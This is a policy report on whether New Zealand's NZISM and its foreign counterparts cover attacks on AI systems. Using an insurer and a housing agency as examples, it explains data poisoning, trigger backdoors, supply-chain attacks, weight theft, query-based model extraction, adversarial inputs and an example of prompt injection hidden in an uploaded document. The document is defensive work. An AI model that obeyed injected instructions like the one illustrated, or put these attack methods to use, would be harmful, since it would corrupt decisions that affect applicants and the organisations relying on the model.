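# Do cybersecurity standards protect AI systems against model theft, data poisoning and related attacks? New Zealand's standards and their counterparts abroad

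## How AI systems are attacked, and what a security standard does

A cybersecurity standard is a published set of requirements or recommendations for protecting computers and the information on them. Governments, banks, hospitals and their suppliers use standards to decide what to protect and how, and to show others that they have done it. Well-known examples are ISO/IEC 27001, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, and the catalogues and frameworks of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). New Zealand government agencies use the New Zealand Information Security Manual (NZISM), under a wider policy called the Protective Security Requirements (PSR). Most of these documents were written for conventional software, meaning programs whose behaviour a person specified line by line.

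In machine learning, developers collect examples, and a training algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model gives acceptable answers on those examples. Nobody writes the rules that the model applies, and in a large model nobody can easily read them from the weights. This gives attackers some openings that conventional software does not. They can tamper with the examples, query the finished model many times, or compose an input that the model will get wrong. The question is whether an organisation that follows its security standard gains protection against these attacks.

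### One model, from data to deployment

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy NIST publishes as AI 100-2 E2025, supplies much of the vocabulary for describing these attacks. It classifies them by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. The attacks are easiest to understand by stage.

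An insurer might build a model to quote prices for home insurance. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a similar model in guidance it wrote with New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies from nine other countries. In their example, a competitor copies the model by querying it. The other details here are hypothetical.

The insurer first gathers its training data, which consists of its own past policies and claims and photographs of houses that it downloads from a public collection. In data poisoning, which can happen at this stage, an attacker inserts or alters some of the data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wishes. The attacker can sometimes do this without a break-in, because the publisher of a large dataset may release only a list of web addresses. An attacker can then buy some of the listed domains and put different content there before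 the insurer downloads it.

Poisoning can make the model worse at everything, which the insurer would probably notice in its ordinary accuracy figures. In targeted poisoning, the attacker changes the model's answers on a few chosen cases, such as the houses of one property developer, and average accuracy barely changes. The attacker can also plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, the model might rate every house with a certain sticker on the door as low risk. A backdoor usually requires the attacker to act twice, once on the training data and again on the input that carries the trigger. The attacker does not always control the labels on the training examples, and attacks that succeed without changing them are called clean-label poisoning.

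Few organisations then train a model from scratch. The insurer would probably download a model that someone else has already trained on millions of images, train it a little further on house photographs (fine-tuning), and rely on open-source libraries throughout. An AI supply-chain attack comes in through a dataset, model, library or service that the victim imports. A malicious supplier can ship a model with a backdoor already in its weights, and Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which such backdoors survived the buyer's own fine-tuning. Familiar practices for checking software suppliers cover part of the problem. A scanner can find known flaws in a model's files, but detecting behaviour that an attacker has trained into the weights requires other methods, which are still immature. A buyer also cannot read through a model's weights as a programmer can read through open-source code.

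Once training ends, the insurer has a file of weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. An intruder, or an employee with access, can commit weight theft by copying these learned parameters from wherever the owner stores or runs them. The NIST taxonomy is of limited help here because Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies, which implies that theft of the weights file is outside their scope. That choice is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks on machine learning itself, but a security officer who took the catalogue for a full list of threats to a model would miss the most direct way to steal one.

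OWASP's *AI Exchange*, an open collaborative guide from a non-profit organisation for software security, sorts threats by where they happen. It lists three routes to model theft separately: an attacker can copy the parameters from a live system, copy them from the engineering environment (a data scientist's version-control system, for example), or reconstruct the model by using it. The guide separates these routes because they require different controls, even though the owner's loss is similar in every case.

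In the last stage, deployment, the insurer puts its model behind a public quotation page that anyone can query. In model extraction, an attacker sends many queries, records the answers, and uses them to rebuild all or part of the model. Training a new model on the recorded answers is called distillation. Vassilev and colleagues cite results that exact extraction is impossible, and that even producing a functionally equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive (NP-hard). These results don't rule out a useful copy, because a competitor needs only an approximate one that quotes similar prices. The taxonomy also uses "model extraction" more broadly than most official guidance does, to include recovery through side channels such as the hardware's electromagnetic emissions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and OWASP both define extraction by inputs and outputs alone. This narrower definition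 is more useful for matching attacks to controls.

Anyone who can send an input can also try to craft a misleading one. An adversarial input is an input designed to make a trained model err, often through a change so small that a person would not notice it. For a model *f* and a genuine input *x*, a common formulation looks for the smallest change *δ* that produces the answer *t* the attacker wants:

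minimise ‖*δ*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*

In the white-box setting, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and can find an adversarial input directly by following the model's gradients (the rates at which its output changes as the input changes). In the black-box setting, the attacker sees only the model's answers to queries, and recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, find an adversarial input that works on it, and try that input on the original. Extraction is therefore often a step towards another attack, because a thief with a good copy of the insurer's model can test attacks on it in private.

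If the insurer adds an assistant built on a language model to read the documents that applicants upload, it also becomes exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that the model reads. An applicant might hide a line in a surveyor's report telling the assistant to record the roof as new. This can work because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on through the same channel, and nothing reliably separates them. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker, from indirect ones, in which a third party plants the text and the user is often the victim.

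The table shows the access each of these attacks requires and the property it damages. For the last column, the taxonomy uses the traditional security categories, with "privacy" in place of the more usual "confidentiality". For generative systems it adds misuse, in which an attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's outputs.

| Stage | Attack | What the attacker needs | What suffers |
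|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Data poisoning | Influence over some of the training data; for a backdoor, usually over a later input as well | Integrity or availability |
| Training | AI supply-chain attack | Control of a dataset, model, library or service that the victim imports | Mostly integrity |
| Storage and running | Weight theft | Access to the machines or accounts that hold the weights | Confidentiality |
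| Deployment | Model extraction | Permission to send queries | Confidentiality |
| Deployment | Adversarial input | Control of an input, and sometimes knowledge of the model | Integrity |
| Deployment | Prompt injection | Permission to send queries, or control of a document that the model will read | Any of these; also misuse |

The taxonomy covers other attacks, such as inferring whether a particular person's record was in the training data and sending inputs that use unusual amounts of computing power. These attacks raise separate questions of privacy law and capacity planning.

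### Attacks on AI and attacks by people using AI

Officials use phrases like "AI threat" both for attacks on AI systems and for attacks on any system by people who use AI as a tool, for instance to find flaws in ordinary software. In a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, open for comment until 30 January 2026, NIST covered the first under the heading "Secure" (protecting the components of AI systems) and the second under "Thwart" (resisting attacks that adversaries carry out with AI). Another heading, "Defend", covers the use of AI by defenders.

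Public statements often concern only AI as a tool for attackers. New Zealand's NCSC and its counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States warned in the *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action on AI* (2026) that the most capable AI models can find and exploit vulnerabilities with unprecedented speed. The NCSC's news release on the first quarter of 2026, *Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents*, made the same point and advised that, for now, basic security measures are the best preparation. This advice is sensible for an agency that expects faster break-ins, but it is not evidence that basic measures stop data poisoning or model extraction.

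The two kinds of attack can overlap, and NIST draws its focus areas as overlapping circles. In weight theft, for example, the target is an AI model but the method is an ordinary intrusion, and an AI agent may well do much of the intruder's work. The term "AI-specific attack" is best kept for attacks that work through a model's training, queries or supply, which are the ones conventional security has the least experience with.

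### Controls, and the documents that contain them

Security standards consist largely of controls, which are individual measures that a standard requires or recommends. Making staff log in with a hardware key is a control, and so is keeping a backup of the training data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends both for AI systems. It reasons that unauthorised access could lead to poisoning or model theft, and that a clean backup lets a victim of poisoning restore the data and retrain. It also recommends watching for frequent, repetitive prompts, which can be a sign of automated prompt injection. Most of its recommendations apply long-established measures to new assets.

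The documents that contain controls come in several types, and people tend to call all of them "standards".

A control catalogue is a long list of specific measures, usually with rules about which systems need which measures. Examples are the NZISM, Australia's Information Security Manual (the Australian ISM) and NIST's Special Publication 800-53, which has more than a thousand entries counting optional enhancements. A reader can check whether a catalogue contains a control against a given attack. Because catalogues are general, their publishers sometimes issue an overlay, which selects and adapts the controls for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* is a project to write overlays for AI, with attention to components such as training data and model weights. It remains in draft. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive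 order of 29 September 2026 has US federal agencies write that term in place of "artificial intelligence".

ISO/IEC 27001 is a different type of standard, a management-system standard. It mainly requires an organisation to follow a process of defining what it is protecting, assessing the risks, choosing controls to treat them, checking the results, and correcting what went wrong. An annex to the 2022 edition lists 93 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any out. So two companies can both comply while using quite different controls. If neither has thought of data poisoning as a risk, both may complete the process without considering it.

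Risk frameworks are more general still. The NIST Cybersecurity Framework describes outcomes, grouped under functions such as Identify, Protect and Detect, and leaves organisations to decide how to achieve them. A framework might include the outcome that an organisation can verify the integrity of its data, but it would not specify how the insurer should do that for ten million photographs from the internet. NIST has long published both high-level frameworks and technical catalogues, as Digital Health Insights noted in its coverage of the overlays, and it intends organisations to use them together.

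Much of the official writing on AI security is non-binding guidance. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is voluntary. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance is a set of questions for organisations to consider, starting with whether they have implemented their own jurisdiction's general security framework. NIST has told organisations that they may use as many or as few suggestions from its planned overlays as apply to them. Guidance can be more current and more specific than any standard, but organisations don't have to follow it, and usually nobody checks whether they do.

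A document of any type can be compulsory for one organisation and optional for another. Government policy can require a ministry to follow a catalogue, and a contract can require the ministry's supplier to follow it too, while an unrelated private firm can choose whether to use it.

### How anyone knows that an organisation complies

Certification means an independent body examines an organisation against a standard and issues a certificate. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate normally lasts three years, with lighter checks in between, and covers only a stated scope. The insurer could hold a valid certificate for its claims department while the team that trains its models works outside that scope.

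In a self-assessment, an organisation judges its own practices, often by scoring them on a maturity scale and reporting the result to an overseer. This takes few enough resources that a government can ask it of every agency. Its weakness is that the people who run the controls, or their colleagues, also assess them.

An audit is an examination of evidence by someone, inside or outside the organisation, who is not responsible for the work being examined. Auditors read records, inspect settings and test samples, so they can find controls that are documented but not in use. They normally assess against the criteria they are given, so an organisation can pass an audit against a standard with no control for model extraction while competitors are copying its models.

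### What it takes for a standard to be adequate

"Does the standard protect the model?" is too coarse to answer. It breaks into three questions that call for different kinds of evidence:

1. Coverage: does the standard contain a control that addresses the attack? The text of the standard settles this.
2. Efficacy: how far does the control, when properly applied, stop or limit the attack? This needs experiments, and to some extent incidents.
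3. Application: do organisations put the control in place, and does anyone check? Surveys, audits and supervisory reviews bear on this.

Suppose a standard requires developers to verify every downloaded dataset against a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Vassilev and colleagues describe this as a basic integrity check, useful against the attacker who buys up domains and swaps the content. The standard therefore covers data poisoning, but the check has limited efficacy. It catches a substitution made after the publisher computed the hash, but not poison that was already in the file, because the file will still match its hash. And if the insurer's developers skip the check to meet a deadline, the company gets no benefit from it, even if the company is certified.

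It is harder to establish whether a control works against AI-specific attacks than it is for much of conventional security. A standard for protecting stored data can prescribe an encryption algorithm that has formal security proofs, at least under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues report that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs. Most defences are supported only by tests against the attacks known at the time, and a better attack can defeat them. A finding that a control works should therefore include its date and describe the attacks the testers tried.

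Even with good answers to all three questions, whether a standard is adequate also depends on the attacker one assumes and on what the model is worth. Suppose the insurer limits each account to 1,000 quotes a day. A curious student will give up, but a competitor that opens 200 accounts can collect 200,000 answers a day. More generally, Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get round query limits and the detection of suspicious queries. But they also argue that testing models for weaknesses before release, though imperfect, can make an attack harder than many would-be attackers are able or willing to attempt.

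The taxonomy deliberately leaves organisations to decide how much remaining risk to accept, because the answer varies too much with context. OWASP suggests weighing the cost of a control against how serious the threat is and how far the control reduces it, then deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. The insurer might lose a few years' advantage over its rivals if its pricing model were copied, so a query limit with some monitoring could be proportionate. The same controls would look inadequate for a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train if the likely thief were a foreign intelligence service.

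## What New Zealand's standards require, and of whom

New Zealand has no single security standard that everyone must follow. Government agencies work under a layered set of documents backed by the Cabinet's authority. Banks, hospitals and power companies work under a mix of statute, supervisors' expectations and voluntary standards. Most other firms have a general duty under the Privacy Act, plus whatever standard they choose or their customers insist on. An AI system falls under the rules that apply to its owner, so a ministry might have to consider hundreds of specific controls for a model that a start-up could run without consulting any.

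### The documents for government agencies

The Protective Security Requirements (PSR) are the top layer, a policy framework based on a 2014 Cabinet directive. One of their information security rules requires agencies to use the NZISM when they classify and handle information. The PSR also require every public service department to have a cyber security framework, but do not specify which one. The NCSC has published its own framework as an example of a good one. It has five functions: guide and govern, identify and understand, prevent and protect, detect and contain, and respond and recover. This framework helps an agency organise its security work, and the technical measures are in the NZISM.

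The current edition of that catalogue is the *New Zealand Information Security Manual* (2025), published by the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC. The manual applies to systems that listed government bodies operate or that others operate for them, so it also covers a contractor that hosts a ministry's model. The GCSB encourages local councils and private companies to use the manual.

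It is not entirely clear how compulsory the manual is. The GCSB states in it that compliance is "not required as a matter of law", although legislation or a Cabinet direction could make the controls binding. It then cites the Cabinet directive behind the PSR as a specific mandate. An agency that disregarded the manual would therefore break no statute, but it would go against what the Cabinet expects and would probably have to explain itself. The Government Chief Information Security Officer (GCISO), a role that the GCSB holds, can set standards for the agencies under its mandate and decide how to check them. The Auditor-General can also use the manual's controls as criteria for a review.

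### How a control binds an agency

Suppose a ministry wants to train a model that sorts benefit applications by urgency. It first decides what the system includes and which of the manual's controls are relevant. A single set of baseline controls covers information classified RESTRICTED or below, including unclassified material. Additional controls apply to information classified CONFIDENTIAL or above.

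Most controls use MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD or SHOULD NOT. The GCSB describes the MUST controls as "systems hygiene" and treats leaving one out as a high risk. A SHOULD control is recommended practice. The ministry may leave one out for a valid reason, such as having substituted something equally strong, but it has to record the decision and have a senior executive accept the remaining risk.

If the ministry cannot apply a MUST control, it has to choose compensating controls, and it can ask for a waiver or an exception. A waiver is temporary. For example, if the ministry's training servers don't yet support the required login method, it might get six months to replace them, but it cannot have full accreditation until it has met the conditions. An exception lets the ministry do without the control for as long as its accreditation lasts. The GCSB's examples are a system that will run for only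 a few hours and a requirement that the agency has no viable way to meet.

The NZISM uses "certification" and "accreditation" differently from ISO/IEC 27001, under which an outside body issues the certificate. In the NZISM, certification is a formal assertion that a system meets the minimum standards and its agreed design, and the agency prepares the evidence itself or has someone prepare it. Accreditation is permission to run the system. The head of the agency or a senior executive usually grants it, and whoever does so accepts the remaining risks. The Director-General of the GCSB grants it only in the most sensitive cases, such as those involving compartmented intelligence. Independent review of a system's security is a SHOULD control.

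So for a typical AI system, the ministry both assembles the evidence and accepts the risk. This isn't unreasonable, since the ministry knows its system best and will answer for its failures. But it works against data poisoning only if someone in the ministry knows that an attacker can poison a training set.

Public-service guidance on Digital.govt.nz tells agencies to certify and accredit every generative AI system, as chapter 4 of the NZISM advises, before making it available to users. How much this protects against AI-specific attacks depends on the controls the certifier has to check.

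### AI in the NZISM

The GCSB published version 3.9 in April 2025 and still listed it as current in July 2026. A gap of that length isn't unusual, since 17 months passed between versions 3.6 and 3.7.

Version 3.9 came out more than two years after ChatGPT, when many agencies were already experimenting with language models, so its changes are a fair indication of the GCSB's priorities. *NZISM 3.8 to 3.9*, a control-by-control comparison, lists 32 new controls, none of which concerns AI. The additions include a minimum password length of 16 characters, multi-factor authentication for remote access, central logging of printers that handle classified material, and the retirement of an old Wi-Fi protocol. The summary in the NCSC's *NZISM v3.9 Release* (2025) describes the same work on authentication, incidents, printing and wireless networks.

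The description in the NCSC's *Te Aratohu Haumaru Mōhiohio i Aotearoa (NZISM) New Zealand Information Security Manual* divides the manual's contents into nine topics, which include asset management, logging, supply chain and vulnerability management but not AI. The manual could still mention AI in passing under any of these topics, but the list suggests that a ministry shouldn't expect a dedicated set of controls for training data, model weights or queries.

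General controls can still apply to an AI system. The manual defines an information asset broadly enough to include data, software and intellectual property, which on any natural reading covers training sets and model weights. A rule about who may open an important file therefore applies to the weights, even if its drafters didn't have AI in mind. The GCSB also writes that it designed the controls to protect against emerging threats as well as known attacks.

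The most useful provision for AI is probably control 5.3.6.C.01, under which agencies SHOULD identify risks specific to the agency or system that could warrant controls beyond those in the manual. A ministry that understands data poisoning can use this to add its own checks on training data. But it is a SHOULD control, and it doesn't list the risks to look for. In good faith, a ministry unaware of poisoning could list only the usual risks of intrusion and data loss and still be accredited. It wouldn't need a waiver for leaving out poisoning, because waivers apply only to controls in the manual.

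The GCSB could change this fairly quickly by issuing a requirement on training data, without waiting for Parliament. Under another control, if it decides that a new standard or policy is particularly important, agencies MUST comply by the date it sets.

### The Minimum Cyber Security Standards

The NZISM is long, and small agencies struggle with it. It allows them to share resources with a larger agency or run on that agency's systems. In October 2025 the NCSC added the much shorter *Minimum Cyber Security Standards* (2025), which concentrate on the basics. They apply to agencies under the GCISO's mandate, and others may adopt them. The ten standards cover risk management, security awareness, knowing which assets matter, configuring software securely, patching, multi-factor authentication, detecting unusual behaviour, least privilege (giving each person only the access they need), data recovery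 and response planning.

The NCSC based its choice of these ten on its assessment of the most likely routes of attack, actual incidents and discussions with agencies. This is a good way to choose basics, but it gives more weight to attacks that agencies have already noticed, and a victim of targeted poisoning may never notice it.

Each standard comes with a maturity model, a scale on which agencies rate their own practice. At level 1, the work is informal and depends on individuals. Level 2, "Planned & Tracked", is the minimum, and at this level designated business units have repeatable practices. At level 3, the whole organisation follows them consistently, and level 4 adds measurement. The PSR's own model has a fifth level, which the NCSC doesn't currently use for these standards.

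The risk management standard requires more systematic work at higher levels. An agency at level 2 adopts a framework for cyber risk, defines how much risk it will tolerate, and regularly reviews changes in the threats it faces for relevance and impact. Someone could raise data poisoning during that review. At level 4, which is above the minimum, the agency also maps emerging threats and vulnerabilities to its own risk profile. For AI, that would mean examining how an attacker could get at each of its models.

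The standards have a narrower scope than the NZISM. They apply to business-critical systems, which an organisation needs for its normal operations, and to externally facing systems that are business-critical or connect to a business-critical system. A ministry's public chatbot may well qualify, but the environment where its data scientists train a model may not if the ministry can operate normally without it. This gap matters because an attacker who wants to alter training data or copy a new model's weights would target that environment first.

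The NCSC assesses compliance through the PSR's assurance process and intends to build a dashboard of performance from agencies' reports. The dashboard will show how many agencies have multi-factor authentication, but it will cover the security of their AI models only to the extent that the ten standards do.

### Finance, health, energy and everyone else

Outside government, the widest legal duty is principle 5 of the Privacy Act 2020. *Re-Engineering NZ Govt Guidance for Trustworthy AI* (Bocacao, Knott and Lensen, 2026) summarises it as requiring anyone who holds personal information to secure it against loss and unauthorised access. The duty doesn't depend on the technology, so it covers customer records in a training set as much as those in a filing cabinet.

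The principle covers only personal information. A home insurer that left its claims data open to intruders would breach the principle. If a competitor copied the insurer's pricing model through the public quotation page, the principle would probably not apply, because prices for invented houses aren't anyone's personal information. Nor would it apply if an attacker planted fake photographs of roofs in a public dataset. Principle 8, which requires organisations to check that personal information is accurate before using it, comes closer to covering data poisoning, but only where the poisoned records are about real people.

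In finance, the Reserve Bank's 2021 guidance on cyber resilience consists of recommendations, but its Operational Resilience Standard will impose requirements from 2028. Banks and other deposit takers will have to identify their critical operations, decide how much disruption is tolerable and get better at recovering from it, according to News Wire's *Reserve Bank warns AI is speeding up cyber-attacks on NZ banks* (2026). These requirements are about keeping services running, but a bank's fraud model with a backdoor would keep running while giving the attacker the answers they want.

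Health organisations have a sector standard, the Health Information Security Framework (HISO 10029), which covers protecting health information in general. The NCSC has voluntary standards for operators of industrial control systems, which run power stations and water plants. The government has become dissatisfied with this arrangement for essential services.

### The planned rules for critical infrastructure

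The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) leads the policy work. In a discussion document, DPMC (2026) called the country's current approach "predominantly voluntary" and judged that investment in the security of critical infrastructure doesn't always match the threats. In *Where is New Zealand heading with cyber security*, the law firm Buddle Findlay describes the approach as light compared with those of Australia, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

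Under DPMC's proposals, critical infrastructure could face mandatory minimum requirements, and critical infrastructure of national significance could have further obligations. About 200 organisations in energy, finance, health, transport, water and other sectors would come under the regime, according to *Why the NIST Cyber Security Framework Matters for NZ's Critical Infrastructure* (Robson, 2026). They might have to report significant incidents within 24 hours, and the most serious failures could cost an organisation up to $5 million or 2% of its turnover. Individual directors could also face criminal penalties of up to $100,000 for a serious breach and $500,000 for a critical one, according to Simpson Grierson's *New Zealand's next cyber era*.

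Some of the affected companies are unconvinced. The energy distributor Powerco told the government that aligning its own framework with the new rules would take considerable effort, and that the consultation document contained little detail and no cost-benefit assessment. It accepted that regulation would probably be justified in some areas, but argued that voluntary mechanisms and information sharing would often improve security at lower cost.

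The consultation closed in April 2026, and on 1 December Robson reported that the submissions were still under review. The regime is still a proposal, and its effect on AI-specific attacks will depend on minimum requirements that the government hasn't settled. Robson, whose employer sells security services, recommends that companies prepare with the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. If the final requirements resemble it, a power company would have to identify and protect its important assets, but would decide for itself whether its demand-forecasting model was one of them and whether poisoning was a realistic danger. The proposed penalties would give directors a strong reason to follow the rules, but wouldn't add a control for training data if the rules had none.

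Two items in DPMC's *Cyber Security Action Plan 2026–2027* could matter as much for AI. The NCSC is to build higher and more consistent security standards into government procurement, which is relevant to AI because an agency is more likely to buy an AI service than to train a model. The Ministry of Justice is to advise on ways to encourage better protection of personal information, including civil penalties under the Privacy Act.

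### Guidance written for AI

Most of the NCSC's advice on AI-specific attacks is in guidance it has signed jointly with foreign agencies. The Australian-led guidance, for example, recommends strong logins and clean backups against poisoning and model theft. The 2023 guidelines on secure AI development, led by the UK NCSC and its American counterpart, warn of both weight theft and model extraction. Guidance from 2024 on deploying AI systems, led by the US National Security Agency (NSA), recommends isolating the storage that holds the weights.

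Two later documents focus on data and suppliers. The NCSC's *AI Data Security* introduces guidance the agency wrote with the NSA and other partners for organisations that use AI, particularly those with sensitive or mission-critical data. The guidance's main areas of risk include maliciously modified data, the data supply chain, and the gradual drift of real-world data away from what the model learned. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (March 2026) introduces joint guidance on AI supply chains for organisations that develop AI or build it into their systems. That guidance covers data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services.

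New Zealand's officials know about these attacks, and ministries can find advice on them, but the guidance isn't binding. The NCSC describes its contents as best practices and encourages organisations to use them. A ministry could adopt all of it as additional controls under the NZISM's provision for system-specific risks, and a well-run ministry probably should. But ministries can comply with the NZISM without reading the guidance, and an auditor working from the NZISM's controls would have no particular reason to ask about it.

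### The official case for existing standards

The government's main statement on AI and its security standards is the NCSC's *Cyber readiness in the Frontier AI era* (June 2026). It advises government bodies that they don't need access to the most advanced AI models to stay protected, that they can achieve readiness by implementing existing measures, and that cyber security fundamentals "remain the most effective defence". Their immediate priorities are to review their compliance with the NZISM, the Minimum Standards, the PSR and the NCSC's framework, confirm which executive is accountable, read the NCSC's guidance on frontier AI, and fix gaps that "AI-enabled threat actors" could exploit.

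That last phrase shows that the NCSC's advice, like its news release on the first quarter of 2026, is about people who use AI to attack ordinary systems. News Wire quotes a similar view of the threat to finance from a paper by the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks. According to the paper, the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it has shrunk from weeks to minutes, but frontier AI "does not fundamentally change the foundations of cyber resilience".

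The NCSC's advice also helps against weight theft, because the thief has to break in somewhere and the fundamentals make that harder. But the advice gives no reason to think the fundamentals protect against poisoned data or model extraction, and the NCSC's earlier guidance suggests they are not enough. Three months before, the NCSC had introduced its supply-chain guidance by saying that AI brings "unique supply chain risks", and had encouraged organisations to combine general best practice with the mitigations in that guidance.

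The NCSC adapted the June advice from an Australian government advisory, and the Australian ISM now contains controls written for AI. Reviewing compliance with the national manual therefore protects AI systems better in Australia than in New Zealand, even where the advice is nearly identical.

Financial regulators took a similar line in October 2026. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand (RBNZ) and the Financial Markets Authority (FMA), which regulates conduct in financial markets, set out what they expect of banks, insurers and other firms. RBNZ and FMA (2026) named increased cyber risk, governance and oversight problems, and growing dependence on third parties. The Reserve Bank's Angus McGregor summarised the approach to controls as "getting the basics right", and the regulators said their expectations build on existing obligations.

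Most of this again concerns attackers who use AI, but the regulators went further than the NCSC did in June. Louise Unger of the FMA said that boards need to know where their business uses AI, understand the risks it brings and be clear about who is accountable for them. This applies to a firm's own models, and a board that took it seriously would eventually ask whether a rival could copy the firm's pricing model. However, the announcement mentions neither model theft nor data poisoning.

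The concern about third parties partly overlaps with the risk of AI supply-chain attacks. According to News Wire, the Reserve Bank is worried that many institutions rely on the same cloud, software or AI providers, so a disruption at one provider could affect several institutions at once. A compromised model from a shared supplier could also affect several institutions, but it would cause no outage, and they might go on using it for months.

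### A proposal for an AI manual

In March 2026 Bocacao and two colleagues at Victoria University of Wellington proposed a New Zealand Artificial Intelligence Manual, modelled on the NZISM, that would bring the government's technical guidance on AI into one place. They object that agencies have to work through separate frameworks, toolkits and checklists from the officials responsible for data, digital services and information security, and that much of this material overlaps. The manual would set out the risks common to all AI techniques, then how those risks differ between techniques and between uses, such as frontline decisions, research and office administration.

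This argument only partly opposes the official position. Bocacao and colleagues think that the existing legislation is sound, at least for the government's own AI systems, and that "unified guidance is all you need". Their main concerns are transparency, privacy, record-keeping and the duty to explain decisions. They would keep the PSR and the NZISM as the source of cyber security rules. They don't test the NZISM against poisoning or theft, so their paper is not evidence that it fails to protect against either.

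Their case bears on security in two ways. If risks differ between AI techniques, then one general control on "software" will be too vague for some models, and a certifier would benefit from a document that distinguishes a small fraud classifier from a bought-in language model. They also describe the Algorithm Charter, in which agencies voluntarily committed to using algorithms in ways the public could trust. Officials later added a toolkit for assessing an algorithm's impact, but nobody enforced it, and no agency has published a completed assessment. The joint guidance on AI security is also voluntary and could easily have the same result.

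A new manual would have this weakness too unless somebody checked compliance with it. For security alone, it would be simpler for the GCSB to add a few requirements on training data, weights and query access to the NZISM, where agencies already have to account for the controls they leave out. This would lose the unified treatment that Bocacao and colleagues want, but agencies would have to answer for the new requirements at their next accreditation.

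## How general security controls match the attacks

Whether the NZISM needs new requirements for AI depends on how well its existing controls cover attacks on AI systems. One way to check is to match each attack on a single AI system to the closest control. Repeating this with ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST's documents shows whether a gap is specific to New Zealand.

### The system and the standards

Suppose a housing agency downloads an open-weight language model, whose publisher lets anyone copy the weights. The agency fine-tunes it on 200,000 of its own case records to rate requests for emergency housing by urgency. Thirty partner bodies, mostly councils and charities, use the model through an API, which lets their software send a case and receive a rating. The agency's information is RESTRICTED or below, so only the manual's baseline controls apply, and many of those are recommendations (SHOULD).

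Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 lists 93 controls, of which 37 are organisational, 8 concern people, 14 are physical and 34 are technological. Each is only a sentence or two long. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, explains how to carry them out, but auditors don't certify organisations against it.

NIST's SP 800-53 is far more detailed. Revision 5 sorts controls into 20 families, such as access control (AC), system and information integrity (SI) and supply chain risk management (SR). NIST also publishes low, moderate and high baselines, which give US federal agencies a starting set of controls. The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0, from 2024, lists 106 short outcomes under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover.

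In the comparison below, a match is rated full if an organisation applying the control in its ordinary sense would be acting against the attack itself. It is rated partial if the control covers only some routes of attack, or helps only once someone adds AI-specific details, and none if the control checks for something else. The ratings measure only coverage, so a full match can still be weak in practice.

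### Stealing the weights

A model's weights are stored in a file, and security standards have always dealt with who can access files. Version 3.9 of the NZISM forbids shared credentials for administrator accounts (16.1.27.C.02), as *NZISM 3.8 to 3.9* records. It also recommends zero trust (16.1.25.C.01), a design in which nobody gets access merely by being inside the network. The GCSB's *Change overview* (2025) also lists phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication among the changes, and the manual has a chapter on cryptography.

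If a thief still gets in, logs may show the copying. The GCSB's *Event Monitoring, Logging and Auditing* (2025) says agencies SHOULD log access to sensitive data and any import or export of data (16.6.10.C.01), and SHOULD have systems that detect unusual behaviour in near real time (16.6.15.C.02). A stricter GCSB rule, which covers an employee who takes a copy home, says agencies MUST hold users accountable for the data they transfer (21.1.6.C.02).

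ISO/IEC 27001 and SP 800-53 have equally direct controls on access, encryption and logging, so all three standards get a full rating here.

The rating depends on somebody recognising the weights as sensitive, which a busy administrator might not do because the original model is public. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) explain in *SAFE-AI*, a framework from the US research organisation MITRE, that once a model has changed after exposure to sensitive information, its owner has to assume that the information is now part of the model and that someone could extract it with the right queries. The fine-tuned weights should therefore get at least as much protection as the case records.

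For the same reason, ordinary software practice fits fine-tuning poorly. The GCSB's *Software Application Development* (2025) recommends separate environments for development, testing and production, with developers making changes only in the development environment (14.4.4.C.01). Code normally moves from less secure environments to more secure ones. But to fine-tune in the development environment, the housing agency has to bring in real case records. It can follow the control and still create its most sensitive file in what is often the least protected of the three environments.

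*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists protecting model weights among the challenges that go beyond traditional software security. That may well be right for a leading AI company whose models are targeted by a foreign intelligence service, but for the housing agency, weight theft is mostly a traditional software security problem.

### Copying the model through the API

Access controls don't prevent extraction by a partner, because the partner's account has permission to query the model. Suppose an employee of one charity sends 5,000 made-up cases a day for 40 days and trains a copy on the 200,000 answers. The employee's login is valid, and encryption only protects the answers from interception by others.

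The remaining control is logging. For web applications, the GCSB lists events to log, such as a user's access to the application and "search engine queries initiated by system users". A case sent to a model is not a search engine query, although an agency could sensibly treat it as one. If the housing agency took the list literally, it might record 40 logins and none of the 200,000 cases. But if it counted the cases from each account and knew that this charity normally sends 50 a day, it could notice the increase on the first morning. The manual supports counting cases, because the GCSB describes monitoring as the way to learn what "normal" looks like.

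The GCSB's *Logging and Alerting in Public Cloud* says that an agency and its cloud provider share responsibility for logging and for detecting anomalies. If the model is hosted in a public cloud, they would therefore have to agree on who counts the queries.

The NZISM recommends considering call rate limiting to counter fraud on internet telephone systems (control 19.5.28.C.06, as reproduced in the mapping of the manual by the Secure Controls Framework, a general catalogue of controls). The manual's sections on logging, software development and content filtering contain no equivalent limit for API queries.

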